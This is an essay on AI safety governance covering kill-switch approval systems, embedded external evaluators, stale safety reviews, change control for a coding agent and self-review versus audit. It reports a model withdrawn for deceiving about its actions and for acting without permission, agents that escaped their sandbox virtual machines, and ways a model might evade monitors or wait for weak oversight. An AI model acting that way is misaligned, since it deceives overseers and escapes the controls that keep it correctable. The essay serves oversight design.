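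The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

The company has also tied approval to the software that runs its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The software running the model must get permission from a central service before producing an answer, and the service denies it if staff have stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If the service fails, it blocks all requests,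 although in November this applied only to research on the most advanced models. Unlike a paper document, this mechanism could let a developer make an approval expire automatically.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought they would put the company "miles ahead" of existing practice if it fully implemented them.

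### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims, which could serve as part of a safety case about scheming:

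1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards it, monitors could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

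These terms are better than a promise of good faith, because readers will at least learn that something is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements give evaluators less access than employees have. Evaluators get some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator who has to know what to ask for may never hear about a problem that an employee would come across by chance.

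OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. Six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could choose a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking the law.

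### When a review expires

Many of the safety components in American nuclear weapons in 2011 were first-generation devices from the 1970s, according to Donnell. Assessors could spend a year on such a part and their findings would still matter for decades. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra reached its first users in early September 2026, and OpenAI planned to release a successor in October before withdrawing that successor. Apollo's four months will end around mid-March 2027. If OpenAI released a model every six weeks, it would have released two newer models by then than the one under review in November.

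A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If important changes arrive at random, the chance that none arrives during a review is

> P(still valid at the end) = e^(−length of review ÷ average time between changes)

If a review takes 30 days and important changes happen every 14 days on average, the chance that none happens during the review is about 12%, so the company would usually approve an outdated version of the system. If it could limit each review to the part of the argument that had changed, and finish in six days, the chance would rise to about 65%.

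But a safety case cannot always be divided into independent parts. Feakins and colleagues object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of development, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A new model is the hardest change to handle, since it can weaken every safeguard that relied on the old model's limits.

Fixed review dates are not enough. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI commits to reconsidering its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, which may be longer than a model is in use. The company also has to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting it to new systems raises the risk. These triggers are more useful than the date because they prompt a review when something relevant changes.

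### Change control for the coding agent

The company could begin by marking what its safety depends on, as Sandia does with "Pentagon S". For the coding agent, this would include the signature check, the network rules, the monitor and its instructions, and the list of people who can switch the monitor off. The agent must not be able to edit any marked item or remove its mark. The company can then decide in advance which changes require another review, and of which parts of the safety argument.

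| Change | What to reopen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or more training of the old one | The red-team results, the monitor's catch rate and its independence from the agent | A more capable model may hide harm better, and training may change its aims |
| A new tool or permission, such as access to email | The list of routes to each forbidden event | The new route may have only one safeguard, or none |
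| A new monitor, or new instructions for it | The catch rate, false alarms and independence | The new monitor may share the agent's blind spots |
| A higher alarm threshold | The catch rate | Fewer alarms usually mean more missed harm |
| Ten times as many agents | The total risk and the reviewers' workload | The target covers all copies, and tired engineers approve more |
| Fewer staff on call at night | The time needed to stop the agent | A model could wait for the slowest hour |
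| A newly discovered flaw in the isolation software | The isolation argument, at once | The barrier was weaker than the company believed |

The last row is easy to miss because nobody at the company has changed anything. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports such a case, in which OpenAI's own red-teaming agents found flaws that let them out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but any safety case that had treated those machines as sound would have been wrong from the start.

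The change need not stop all work. If the agent gets a new tool, the company can withhold it and let the agent keep using the old ones until the review is done. If there is a new model, the company can keep running the old one. But an isolation flaw is already a danger, so the company should stop the agent before starting the review.

Most changes should not trigger a new review of the safety argument. If even a new dashboard colour did, engineers would soon learn to describe changes in ways that avoided review.

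### Developers as their own reviewers

Developers have a reasonable case for reviewing their own systems, because they know those systems best. An outsider who needs a month to understand the software may report too late, and every outsider with access to a model's files is another person who could steal them. Internal review is also the normal arrangement. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists the bodies involved, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

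Internal review can also stop a release. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Mowshowitz reports that Altman described this as an ordinary business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest favoured the same choice, so the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

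They will often conflict. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December shared thresholds at which all developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The executives who can veto a training run are under the same competitive pressure.

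A company that reviews itself also decides what outsiders learn and when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes six incidents that OpenAI first made public in September 2026, including one from October 2025. In the same article, Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, accepts that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine.

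Internal reviewers can handle each week's changes, while outside auditors check whether those reviewers reopened the safety argument when they should have. An auditor could take a random sample of the changes the company passed without a review, much as engineers sample weapons from the stockpile. If the company had wrongly passed a tenth of these changes, a sample of 29 would probably include at least one of the mistakes. The findings would remain useful after the company replaced the model, because the same people would probably handle the next model's changes in the same way. But the audit cannot establish that any particular model is safe to run, so the company would still need outside evaluators to test the model itself.
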